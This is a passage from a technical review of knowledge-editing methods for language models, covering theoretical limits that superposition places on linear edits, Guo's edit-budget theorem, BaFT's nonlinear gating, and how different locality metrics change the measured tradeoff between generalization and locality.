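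They also expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, which would happen if all the disturbances pointed the same way. But they measured an average $p$ of about zero, so the contributions should partly cancel, and a sum of $n$ independent terms of this kind typically grows with $\sqrt{n}$. The two growth rates give very different totals after thousands of edits.

Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 CounterFact facts that all their models could complete, in eleven models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer they examined had some that were not. The distribution of values had a sharper peak at zero in larger models, which suggests that larger models store facts in more nearly perpendicular directions.

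The most extreme pairs probably have little to do with superposition. In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts had a $p$ of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. One pair was the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and another was Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The likely cause is that the two subjects in each pair end in the same letters or digits, although Hu and colleagues suggest that such facts are closely related. GPT-J's first layer computes a subject's key from its last token alone, so subjects with the same last token have identical keys there. An edit at that layer could not change Mayakovsky's native language without changing Bukovsky's. ROME avoids this particular problem by editing a later layer, where the model has combined the tokens of the name.

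Overlap alone does not prove that a harmless edit is impossible. The keys in these models have thousands of dimensions, so an editor working with 128 keys could choose a direction that separates them better than ROME's does. A proof that covers every linear editor needs a stronger assumption.

### When every harmless change is zero

The stronger assumption is that the other facts' keys span the space, meaning that any vector is a weighted sum of them. Let $\Delta$ be the matrix that the editor adds to the weights, and suppose that it leaves every other fact alone, so $\Delta k_j = 0$ for each of their keys. Write the edited key as $k_* = \sum_j c_j k_j$. Then

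$$\Delta k_* = \sum_j c_j\,\Delta k_j = 0$$

and the edit has no effect on its own fact. The same reasoning applies to any other vector, so $\Delta$ is zero.

Conversely, if $k_*$ is not a weighted sum of the other keys, there is an exact edit that leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged. It uses the part of $k_*$ that is perpendicular to all of them.

AlphaEdit's projection requires directions that the preserved keys don't use. *AlphaEdit* (2024) concludes that the projection leaves preserved knowledge unaffected. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the preserved keys typically span the space, in which case, by the proof above, AlphaEdit could make no edits at all. In practice, AlphaEdit treats directions that the keys use very little as unused, with a cutoff such as 0.02.

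Because of this approximation, each edit slightly disturbs the preserved facts. During 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit's total disturbance kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. The BetaEdit editor restores the penalty on disturbing preserved keys that AlphaEdit had dropped, which reduces the disturbance but cannot remove it. BetaEdit reportedly remains effective after 10,000 edits.

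### The least possible disturbance

If some disturbance is unavoidable, its size matters. Suppose a layer stores $n$ facts in $d$ dimensions, with $\alpha = n/d > 1$ facts per dimension. An edit must change the value at one key $k_*$ by $\delta$ while disturbing the other $n - 1$ facts as little as possible. Finding the smallest mean square disturbance takes four steps.

1. Let $C$ be the sum of $kk^\top$ over the other keys. The matrix that minimizes the total squared disturbance is ROME's update with this $C$, and the total is $\|\delta\|^2 / q$, where $q = k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*$.
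2. Let $G = C + k_*k_*^\top$, the sum over all $n$ keys, and let $h = k_*^\top G^{-1} k_*$. A standard identity for inverse matrices gives $h = q/(1+q)$, so $1/q = 1/h - 1$.
3. Each key has its own $h$. Added over all $n$ keys, these come to the trace of $G^{-1}G$, which is $d$. The average $h$ is therefore $d/n = 1/\alpha$. If the keys are random unit vectors, they are all in much the same position, so $h \approx 1/\alpha$ for the edited key too.
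4. The total squared disturbance is then about $\|\delta\|^2(\alpha - 1)$. Dividing by the number of other facts, roughly $\alpha d$, gives

$$\text{mean square disturbance} \approx \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{d}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

With $d = 4096$ and $\alpha = 2.1$, the root mean square disturbance to the other keys is about 1.1 percent of the edit's size. It would be about 1.6 percent if the editor used only the direction of $k_*$. Taking the other keys into account therefore reduces the disturbance, but the reduction shrinks as $\alpha$ grows.

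Random keys are convenient but not essential. Because $1/h$ is convex, uneven values of $h$ with the same mean can only raise the average of $1/h$. If each fact is equally likely to be edited, no set of keys that spans the space can do better on average than the formula gives.

If every unrelated fact received a disturbance of 1 percent, most answers would probably stay the same. But a low average can again hide serious damage to a few nearby subjects. The mean square would be the same if one fact in about 7,800 received the whole edit and the rest received nothing. Real keys are closer to this second case than random keys are, since Hu and colleagues found many values of $p$ near zero and a few large ones.

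The calculation so far involves only the edited key, so the conflict is between locality and reliability. Generalization requires the edit to reach several wordings. If $g$ wordings all have the same key, editing all of them causes no more disturbance than editing one. If their keys have no whitened similarity to one another, the least mean square disturbance is about $g$ times as large. With ten such wordings, the root mean square disturbance rises from 1.1 to about 3.6 percent. Linear editing in a crowded space therefore involves a tradeoff between generalization and locality, whose size depends on how widely the wordings' keys are scattered.

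### Guo's theorem and the editing budget

*The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis, turns superposition into a limit on how many edits a model can take. The thesis models the edited layer as a $d \times d$ matrix that maps feature keys $w_i$ to values $v_i$. It assumes that there are more features than dimensions and that the overlap between any two keys is at most $c/\sqrt{d}$, for some constant $c$. By the theorem, an edit that changes $v_i$ to $v_i'$ must disturb a randomly chosen other feature by an average of at least

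$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|v_i' - v_i\|\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

The proof starts from the smallest matrix that makes the edit, which disturbs every feature that overlaps the edited one. The editor can add a correction, but the correction must not affect the edited key, so it has only $d - 1$ dimensions in which to protect the $n - 1$ other features. Guo argues that a fraction of about $1 - 1/\alpha$ of these features must keep their original disturbance.

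This last step is not justified, because a correction can spread the remaining disturbance over all the features instead of repairing some completely and leaving the rest as they were. The proof also treats $c/\sqrt{d}$ as the minimum overlap between two keys, although the assumption makes it the maximum. The main conclusion still holds, because the argument about spanning keys shows that some disturbance is unavoidable. The theorem's figure for the size of that disturbance is also reasonable. For Llama-2 7B, it is 0.9 percent of the edit's size, close to the 1.1 percent above.

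A more serious limitation is that the theorem uses "perfect generalization" to mean that the stored key $w_i$ returns the new value $v_i'$, which this report calls reliability. Rewording the question produces a different key, and the theorem doesn't cover paraphrases, so an edit could satisfy its condition exactly and still fail whenever someone rewords the question.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* treats a fact as a family of queries. It proves that an edit based on a single key has the strongest average effect across the family when that key is the family's mean, and a weaker effect when the key comes from only one wording. It also proves that no single edit of this kind can work for both a question and its reverse, such as asking for a person's mother tongue and asking who has that mother tongue, though one edit for each direction is enough.

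To get a budget, Guo adds up the disturbance from successive edits until it reaches a tolerance $\tau$. If each edit has size $\eta$, the number of edits is

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

For Llama-2 7B, the thesis uses $d = 4096$, $\alpha = 2.1$, $c = 1.10$, $\eta = 0.87$ and $\tau = 0.1$, which gives 12.8, or about 13 edits. After that, Guo recommends retraining.

The formula assumes that the disturbances add up in full, but its derivation treats the edits as independent. Under that treatment, the variance of the disturbance is proportional to $K$, so its typical size grows with $\sqrt{K}$. Using this variance with the same numbers gives a budget of about 85 edits, and the budget grows with $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$.

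Guo also chose the tolerance, setting it at the point where the model's memory for other facts measurably declines. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 increases the budget from 6 edits to 19. The match between the 13 predicted edits and the observed decline in Llama-2 7B is therefore not a fully independent test.

The matrix in the theorem also differs from the one that ROME edits. In Llama-2 7B, ROME edits a matrix that takes keys with 11,008 dimensions and returns values with 4,096. An $\alpha$ of 2.1 implies about 8,600 features, which could all have linearly independent keys in 11,008 dimensions, in which case the theorem would not apply. The condition probably does hold, because a 7-billion-parameter model surely stores more than 8,600 things worth protecting, but the thesis's numbers don't establish it.

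### Tests of the budget

Guo edited Llama-2 7B repeatedly with ROME and MEMIT and checked how many of 5,000 TriviaQA facts the model retained:

| Edits | ROME: edits that worked | ROME: facts retained | MEMIT: edits that worked | MEMIT: facts retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 90.8% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 90.7% | 84.1% | 92.8% | 90.4% |
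| 25 | 84.9% | 74.3% | 89.2% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 76.2% | 58.1% | 84.1% | 72.9% |

The thesis takes 90 percent retention as the limit and reports that ROME reaches it at about 15 edits. MEMIT spreads its changes over three layers, so the theory triples the predicted limit to 38 edits. Guo reports an observed limit of about 25, well below that prediction. The table implies an even lower limit. MEMIT's retention is 90.4 percent after 15 edits and 83.7 percent after 25, so it must fall below 90 percent soon after the 15th edit. ROME's retention falls below 90 percent between 10 and 15 edits.

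The predictions match observations better across models. They range from 4.7 edits for GPT-2 Small to 13.6 for Mistral-7B, and each observed limit is within one edit of its prediction. This supports the idea that wider models tolerate more edits, but it is weaker evidence for the exact $\sqrt{d}$ rule because other constants vary too. Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B all have a width of 4,096, but their predicted limits are 11.4, 12.8 and 13.6 edits.

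Guo also tested ROME with updates of higher rank, which can change the matrix in several independent directions. In theory, the limit on the number of edits can grow in proportion to the rank, apart from a correction of order $r^2/d$. The rank-one limit was 13 edits, so proportional growth would give 130 at rank 10, but the observed limit was 89. Guo attributes the shortfall to the correction, but $r^2/d$ is only 0.024 at that rank, so the correction would need a very large constant to explain the gap.

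### Thirteen edits and two thousand

A budget of 13 seems hard to reconcile with published tests that make thousands of edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated AlphaEdit's test of 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama3-8B. The edited model scored 93 percent on paraphrases, but its score on nearby subjects fell from 89 to 69 percent.

Guo argues that the theorem does not apply to three other editors with reported capacities far above 13. One keeps its edits in an external memory, one works with features that have been separated from each other, and the third, AlphaEdit, constrains its updates differently. The external-memory editor is clearly exempt, since a lookup in a separate store is not a linear change to a shared matrix. But AlphaEdit makes linear changes to the model's own weights, so its reported capacity needs another explanation.

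Part of the answer is the standard for failure, since Guo's budget runs out when the model loses a tenth of its other facts. By that standard, AlphaEdit's 20-point drop on nearby subjects would also exceed the budget, even though the model still gives the new answers reliably.

If the disturbances from different edits are independent, the least-disturbance calculation implies that they displace a typical unrelated value by about 4 percent of an edit's size after 13 edits and 51 percent after 2,000. If they all pointed the same way, the displacement after 2,000 edits would be more than 22 times an edit's size, and the model could hardly have kept as many of its answers as it did. These rough figures assume random keys, but they suggest that adding up the full size of every disturbance greatly exaggerates the long-run damage.

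These arguments don't explain why ROME did so badly in Guo's test. By the same calculation, 50 edits should displace unrelated values by only 8 percent of an edit's size, yet the model lost about 42 percent of its facts. The editing method probably caused much of this loss. ROME makes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, while AlphaEdit includes the keys of earlier edits in its calculation. *BetaEdit* proves that including those keys makes the total weight change smaller, assuming that the edits do not pull against each other.

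The figure of 13 is therefore best read as an estimate for one kind of editor at one tolerance, rather than a capacity limit that superposition imposes on the model. Even AlphaEdit seems to have some limit, since Suresh and Hariharan found that its performance held for up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000.

### A change that is both large and smooth

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning*, make an argument that does not depend on how many facts a model stores. It concerns ReFT, a method that leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal vectors at a few token positions. ReFT replaces each selected vector $h$ with

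$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Ah + b - Rh)$$

The matrices $R$ and $A$ and the vector $b$ are learned and are the same for every input, so $\Phi$ is a linear map plus a constant.

The argument assumes that the model gives the new answer if its vector equals some target $t$, and that every vector $h$ is surrounded by a ball of radius $\varepsilon(h)$ within which the model's knowledge stays the same. An edit has to move the old vector $h_0$ to $t$. It counts as general if it moves the whole ball around $h_0$ into the ball around $t$.

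Liu and colleagues prove that such an edit must move some close, unrelated vectors out of their own balls. The proof compares how far $\Phi$ moves an unrelated vector $u$ with how far it moves $h_0$.

1. Let $H = R^\top(A - R)$. The movement at $u$ is $\Phi(u) - u = (t - h_0) + H(u - h_0)$, which is the movement at $h_0$ plus a term that depends on the distance between the two vectors.
2. Generality limits how quickly the movement can vary. The map $I + H$ has to fit a ball of radius $\varepsilon(h_0)$ into one of radius $\varepsilon(t)$, so it can stretch no vector by more than $\varepsilon(t)/\varepsilon(h_0)$. It follows that $H$ can stretch no vector by more than $1 + \varepsilon(t)/\varepsilon(h_0)$.
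3. The movement at $u$ is therefore at least

$$\|t - h_0\| - \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon(t)}{\varepsilon(h_0)}\right)\|u - h_0\|$$

If this is larger than $\varepsilon(u)$, the unrelated vector leaves its ball.

Suppose all the balls have radius 1, the target is 10 units from $h_0$, and the ball around $u$ just touches the one around $h_0$, so their centres are 2 units apart. The edit must then move $u$ by at least $10 - 2 \times 2 = 6$ units, which takes it far outside its ball. A linear change this large cannot disappear over such a short distance while still affecting every vector near $h_0$ in the same way.

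The theorem requires an unrelated input that close. In the same example, damage is no longer guaranteed once $u$ is 4.5 units away. Liu and colleagues write that the method will inevitably damage some irrelevant knowledge, but they prove this only for neighbours that meet their conditions, and they don't measure how many real facts meet them.

The generality condition is demanding because it covers every direction around $h_0$, including directions in which no real paraphrase lies. If real paraphrases vary in only a few directions, the edit could change rapidly in the others and might leave a neighbour there unaffected. The condition is also weak in one respect, since it covers only vectors within a small ball and so excludes any paraphrase whose vector is far from the original. An answer outside the ball is no longer guaranteed to be safe, but it may still be correct.

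### Weights that depend on the input

BaFT, the editor that Liu and colleagues propose, escapes the theorem by making the update nonlinear. ReFT's change is a sum of changes along $r$ perpendicular directions $r_1, \dots, r_r$, and BaFT gives each of them a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\Phi(h) = h + \sum_{k=1}^{r} w_k(h)\,r_k\,(a_k^\top h + b_k - r_k^\top h)$$

A small logistic regression on the vector $h$ computes each weight $w_k(h)$. If every weight is always 1, BaFT is the same as ReFT. If the weights are close to 1 at $h_0$ and close to 0 at $u$, the edit can make a large change at $h_0$ and almost none at $u$. Step 1 of the proof no longer holds, because no single matrix $H$ describes the change everywhere.

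The weights work like a soft scope gate for each direction and have the same limitations. A logistic regression separates vectors with a flat boundary, so one weight can't isolate an edited fact that has unrelated neighbours on all sides. Several weights can do better, but no choice of weights can separate two inputs that have the same vector.

After 1,000 zsRE edits made one after another, Liu and colleagues report these results:

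| Model | Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | ReFT | 58% | 56% | 73% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | BaFT | 63% | 60% | 98% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | ReFT | 48% | 45% | 64% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | BaFT | 50% | 49% | 93% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct | ReFT | 50% | 46% | 65% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct | BaFT | 48% | 45% | 92% |

BaFT gained 25 to 29 points of locality over ReFT and lost at most one point of generalization. This is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because BaFT differs from ReFT in its training as well as its weights. BaFT also trains on examples of unrelated knowledge, with a penalty like the one in WISE that keeps the weights low on those examples.

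An ablation with 100 edits to LLaMA-2-7B separates the two changes:

| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| One weight for all directions | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| A weight for each direction | 77% | 71% | 86% |
| One weight, with the locality penalty | 67% | 61% | 99% |
| A weight for each direction, with the locality penalty (BaFT) | 73% | 67% | 98% |

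Separate weights alone raised locality by only 2 points and did not lower generalization. Adding the penalty raised locality by another 12 points and lowered generalization by 4. Most of the improvement in locality therefore came with the examples of what the edit should leave alone, and part of the tradeoff remained even though the theorem no longer applied. The separate weights mainly reduced the loss of generalization from the penalty, since reaching nearly the same locality with a single shared weight lowered generalization by another 6 points.

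## How the choice of metric changes the measured tradeoff

The proofs about limits on editing concern how far an edit moves a model's internal vectors. In experiments, researchers instead score the model's answers, and they use at least half a dozen methods to do so. The choice of method affects which editor looks best and sometimes whether there appears to be a tradeoff.

### The CounterFact scores

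On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues score all three requirements by comparing two probabilities. Let $P'$ be the edited model's probabilities, $o^*$ the new object and $o^c$ the old one. Then

- efficacy is the share of edit prompts with $P'(o^*) > P'(o^c)$
- the paraphrase score is the share of paraphrases with $P'(o^*) > P'(o^c)$
- the neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about nearby subjects with $P'(o^c) > P'(o^*)$.

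The Darrieux edit counts as successful if "English" is more probable than "French" after her name, and the fact about Montesquieu counts as preserved if "French" is more probable than "English" after his. The probabilities of other words don't affect either score. Suppose the unedited model gives "French" 60 percent and "English" 2 percent for Montesquieu. If an edit cuts "French" to 5 percent, raises "English" to 4 percent and makes "Latin" the top answer at 70 percent, the neighbourhood score still counts the fact as preserved.

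This comparison is easy to pass, and even unedited GPT-J does so on 83.0 percent of the prompts about nearby subjects. In the paper that introduced GEDIT, Liu and colleagues argue that such comparisons overestimate how well editors perform, and they instead require the recorded answer to be the model's top prediction. Under that requirement, unedited GPT-J scores 14.3 percent on CounterFact locality. So on most of the prompts that pass the comparison, the old object wasn't the model's top prediction even before editing, and the comparison can't show whether an edit changed the top prediction.

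Meng and colleagues also report magnitudes, which are the average differences between the two probabilities. To combine the three main scores, they use the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{efficacy}} + \frac{1}{\text{paraphrase}} + \frac{1}{\text{neighbourhood}}}$$

### The original evidence for a tradeoff

These are the 2022 results for GPT-J on 2,000 CounterFact records. The fifth column gives the old object's average lead over the new one, in percentage points, on prompts about nearby subjects. All other columns are percentages.

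| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Old object's lead | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | −50.7 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 6.8 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | −6.0 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 5.2 | 91.5 |

The tradeoff is clearest in fine-tuning, where limiting the weight changes preserves most facts about nearby subjects but halves the paraphrase score. The trained editors show a similar pattern on GPT-2 XL. MEND scored 65.4 percent on paraphrases and 37.9 percent on nearby subjects in its standard form, but 97.0 and 5.5 percent after training on CounterFact. The same training took De Cao and colleagues' editor from 75.4 and 30.9 percent to 95.8 and 6.9 percent.

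ROME appears almost free of the tradeoff in this table, but it weakened the old answers more than the limited version of fine-tuning did. The two methods have nearly the same neighbourhood score, at 78.9 percent for ROME and 78.6 percent for limited fine-tuning. However, ROME reduced the old object's lead by 29 percent, while limited fine-tuning reduced it by 7 percent. The lead was only 7.3 points before editing because GPT-J gives many of these answers a low probability.

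### What CounterFact+ changed

CounterFact+ puts the edit sentence in front of each prompt about a nearby subject, which lowers every editor's neighbourhood score and changes which editor scores best. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that, on all three models they tested, ROME or MEMIT scored best with the original prompts and limited fine-tuning scored best with CounterFact+. On GPT-2 XL, the scores fell from 76 to 14 percent for ROME, from 77 to 32 for MEMIT and from 71 to 38 for limited fine-tuning, compared with 78 to 52 for the unedited model. In the 2022 paraphrase tests on the same model, ROME scored 96.4 percent and limited fine-tuning 48.7. ROME therefore beats limited fine-tuning on both generalization and locality when locality is measured with the original prompts. There is a tradeoff between the two editors only with CounterFact+, where limited fine-tuning has far better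 locality but still generalizes far worse.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also wanted a score that covers the whole vocabulary. After their edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre also makes the model favour words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". Comparing "Paris" with "Rome" would miss this. Their neighbourhood KL divergence compares the unedited probabilities $P$ with the edited probabilities $P'$ for every possible next token $w$:

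$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

The divergence also accounts for the drop in the unedited model's score, because both models receive the same prompt and any effect of the extra sentence that is equal in both adds nothing to the divergence. On GPT-J, adding the sentence multiplied the divergence by about 1.6 for limited fine-tuning, 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, so most of the damage that CounterFact+ reveals is real.

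The absolute values are harder to interpret. ROME's divergence on CounterFact+ is 0.000018, which would be undetectable if it were a sum over the vocabulary. The code probably averages over the vocabulary's roughly 50,000 tokens instead of summing, in which case the true divergence is about 0.9. The ratios between editors would be the same either way.

Even these two scores can rank editing methods differently. On GPT-2 XL with the CounterFact+ prompts, limited fine-tuning has the best neighbourhood score, but MEMIT has a slightly lower divergence.

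### Locality without an answer key

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to any locality score that relies on reference answers, because those answers are a poor record of how the model behaved before the edit. They find three faults with such scores.

The answer key may not match what the model would have output. The model may not have learned the fact, or its wording may differ, for example "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

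Scores that use teacher forcing also reward fluency. The scorer feeds the model the recorded answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts each next token. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are easy to predict regardless of the question.

Exact matching and comparing two probabilities both score each prompt as right or wrong, although an edit can change a model's behaviour by any amount. Exact matching is so strict that almost every editor fails, but most pass when the metric is the more lenient one that compares two probabilities.

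To see how common the mismatch is, Liu and colleagues had unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct freely answer 2,000 locality questions from zsRE, and gpt-5-nano judged whether each reply agreed with the recorded answer. Only 33 percent of the replies agreed, compared with 51 percent on CounterFact.

They then scored the unedited model separately on the questions it had answered correctly and those it had not:

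| Test set and score | Replies that agreed with the key | Replies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE, exact match | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| zsRE, tokens correct under teacher forcing | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact, exact match | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| CounterFact, old object more probable than new | 97.6% | 81.2% |

On zsRE, teacher forcing barely distinguishes the prompts a model answers correctly from those it answers wrongly. The CounterFact comparison does somewhat better, but it still marks as correct 81.2 percent of the prompts the model answered wrongly. Fluency may be only part of the reason, since CounterFact's false objects were improbable from the start, and even a model that has learned little about the fact may assign the old object a higher probability.

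Other papers avoid some of these faults. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* counts a fact as damaged only if the unedited model had it right. Jeong and colleagues count how often the edited and unedited models predict the same token, but only at the positions of a recorded answer, under teacher forcing. KLOD's locality of 44.75 percent is therefore a share of token predictions, not of whole answers, and isn't comparable with a neighbourhood score.

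Liu and colleagues use no answer key at all. They compare the two models' predictions for the token that follows the prompt, using KL divergence and a second measure that is easier to read. If $S_k$ is the set of the unedited model's $k$ most likely next tokens and $S'_k$ is the edited model's, then

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}$$

Top-1 overlap is the share of prompts for which the most likely next token stays the same after the edit. For top-5 overlap, a prompt scores 80 percent if four of the five most likely tokens remain in the top five, in any order.

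### Turning one setting up and down

MEMIT has a setting, $\lambda$, that determines how heavily it penalizes changes to the outputs for other keys. Its usual value is 15,000. Liu and colleagues varied it by a factor of 100 in each direction, making 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch each time:

| $\lambda$ | Old object more probable than new | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
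|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

The older score falls by 2.6 points from the strongest penalty to the weakest, while top-1 overlap falls by 21.3 points. A researcher who looked only at the older score might conclude that weakening the penalty barely reduces locality, even though the model's most likely next token has changed on about a quarter of the prompts.

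Liu and colleagues also say that scores based on an answer key correlate weakly with the strength of the penalty. They measure agreement in ranking with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For exact matching and teacher-forced accuracy, $\tau$ ranged from 0.07 to 0.87 depending on the model and test set. For the probability comparison on CounterFact, it was high on all three models, at 0.87 on Llama, 0.97 on GPT-2 XL and 1.00 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probability comparison was also more sensitive on the other two models than on Llama, and on Qwen it fell from 85.5 to 68.5 percent across the same range of $\lambda$. It therefore mostly puts the settings in the right order, but on Llama it makes the differences between them look very small.

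The perfect correlations for the new measures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Liu and colleagues use the size of the disturbance inside the edited layers as their standard, and a score that registers every small change in the output will naturally correlate with that size. The correlations show that the new measures are sensitive, but not that every change they detect matters to a user.

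The sweep includes no generalization scores. It shows how much locality each setting gives up, but not what the editor gains in return.

### Ten editors after 2,000 edits

Liu and colleagues ran a separate comparison that does include generalization, testing ten editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with 2,000 edits. The table omits NAMET, PRUNE and RECT because their results were almost the same as MEMIT's. "Older score" means the probability comparison on CounterFact and teacher-forced token accuracy on zsRE.

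| Editor | CounterFact: generalization | CounterFact: older score | CounterFact: KL | zsRE: generalization | zsRE: older score | zsRE: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 89.3% | 0 | 37.6% | 38.6% | 0 |
| WISE | 11.8% | 83.4% | 0.09 | 2.0% | 39.3% | 1.75 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2% | 87.2% | 0.63 | 86.9% | 45.3% | 0.92 |
| MEMIT | 80.3% | 87.7% | 0.43 | 88.4% | 43.3% | 0.59 |
| EMMET | 89.7% | 87.3% | 0.54 | 92.1% | 42.7% | 0.69 |
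| AdaEdit | 91.6% | 84.1% | 1.09 | 90.3% | 48.0% | 2.19 |
| PMET | 92.3% | 83.9% | 1.15 | 90.6% | 47.8% | 2.29 |
| RLEdit | 51.5% | 49.2% | 5.62 | 69.2% | 36.7% | 3.51 |

On CounterFact, AdaEdit and PMET generalize better than MEMIT, at about 92 percent against 80, but with more than twice the KL divergence. EMMET achieves most of that gain with much less added divergence, so the tradeoff over that range is less steep than the other three editors alone would suggest. EMMET generalizes 9.4 points better than MEMIT with 0.11 more divergence, while PMET generalizes only 2.6 points better than EMMET with another 0.61, which is about 20 times as much added divergence per point.

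There is no second step on zsRE, because EMMET generalizes better than AdaEdit and PMET and also preserves locality better, with less than a third of their divergence.

A measured frontier, meaning the best locality at each level of generalization, depends on the editors, edits and model tested. For the same model, AdaEdit and PMET are on the frontier with one test set but not near it with another. The order of the editors also changes with the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT beats EMMET, AdaEdit and PMET on both generalization and divergence in the CounterFact test. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit beats all three on both measures, with 99.1 percent generalization and a divergence of 0.98, although on Llama it did worse than plain MEMIT.

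The table also has only one point per editor. A milder version of PMET might do as well as EMMET on CounterFact. Using the same setting everywhere doesn't make the comparison fair either. In their work on GEDIT, Liu and colleagues found that a penalty of 15,000 was too strong for Llama, where many edits failed, and too weak for GPT-J, where locality suffered. To show that one editor has a better tradeoff than another, a researcher would need to vary the strength of both and compare the resulting curves.

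Much of this would not show up in the older scores. On zsRE, AdaEdit and PMET have the best older locality scores of all ten editors, at 48.0 and 47.8 percent, but only RLEdit has a higher divergence than these two. Most of the edited models also score better on the older locality measure than the unedited model, which makes no sense for a measure of how little has changed.

Liu and colleagues also report that the older scores produce almost unrelated rankings of the ten editors on the two test sets ($\tau$ = −0.09), while the rankings by KL divergence agree much more closely ($\tau$ = 0.75). The −0.09 is slightly unfair because it compares two different scores, the probability comparison on CounterFact and token accuracy on zsRE. Exact matching, which they applied to both test sets, gives a $\tau$ of 0.28.

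### What the next token leaves out

The form of the answers likely explains the odd zsRE scores. An unedited chat model tends to answer a question in a full sentence. The zsRE edits pair questions with bare answers, and 2,000 of them may teach the model to give bare answers too. The recorded answers would then become more probable even for facts that no edit touched, and the older score would rise.

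The same change would affect KL divergence and top-1 overlap in the opposite direction. If the model used to begin its reply with "Montesquieu's native language was" and now answers "French", the most likely first token has changed and the overlap for that prompt is zero, although the answer is the same. MEMIT's top-1 overlap is 46.0 percent on zsRE and 76.8 percent on CounterFact, where the prompts are unfinished sentences and the answer usually comes next. Some of the apparent damage on zsRE may therefore be a change of style. This still counts under a strict definition of locality, because the model's behavior has changed, but it is a different kind of harm from forgetting a fact.

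The opposite error is also possible. If the edited model's output still begins with "Montesquieu's native language was" but continues with "English", the prediction for the first token may have barely changed, so measuring only that prediction would indicate good locality. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction after the prompt doesn't capture longer-range dependencies or other valid continuations. The measure is most reliable for prompts like CounterFact's, but these don't cover other facts about the edited subject.

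### The same edits under three scoring methods

In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored the same edits on the same prompts in three ways. They made CounterFact edits to GPT-J in batches of 16, then compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, checked each token under teacher forcing, and searched 20 tokens of generated text for the right answer. One of their editors puts the whole batch of new facts in the prompt, and another puts in only the four that a search model finds most relevant. A third, LoRA, trains a small adapter on the edits.

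| Scoring method | No edit | Whole batch in prompt | Retrieved facts in prompt | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two probabilities | 61.4% | 79.4% | 80.0% | **86.6%** | 68.8% |
| Token by token | 9.5% | **39.1%** | 36.5% | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Generated text | 20.0% | **51.1%** | 50.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% |

MEMIT is the best editor by the comparison that CounterFact normally uses and the worst when each token has to be the top prediction. (Pohl and colleagues write that it is also the worst on generated text, but by their own figures LoRA is lower on both of the models they tested.)

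One possible reason is that an editor that puts new facts in the prompt makes the model read them before every question, including questions about nearby subjects. The CounterFact+ condition is similar, and it lowered even unedited GPT-J's score on the probability comparison by 20 points. MEMIT changes the weights and adds nothing to the prompt, so it doesn't have this problem on the standard test. This explanation can't be confirmed from the published figures, because each one is a single accuracy for the whole test set and doesn't separate generalization from locality.

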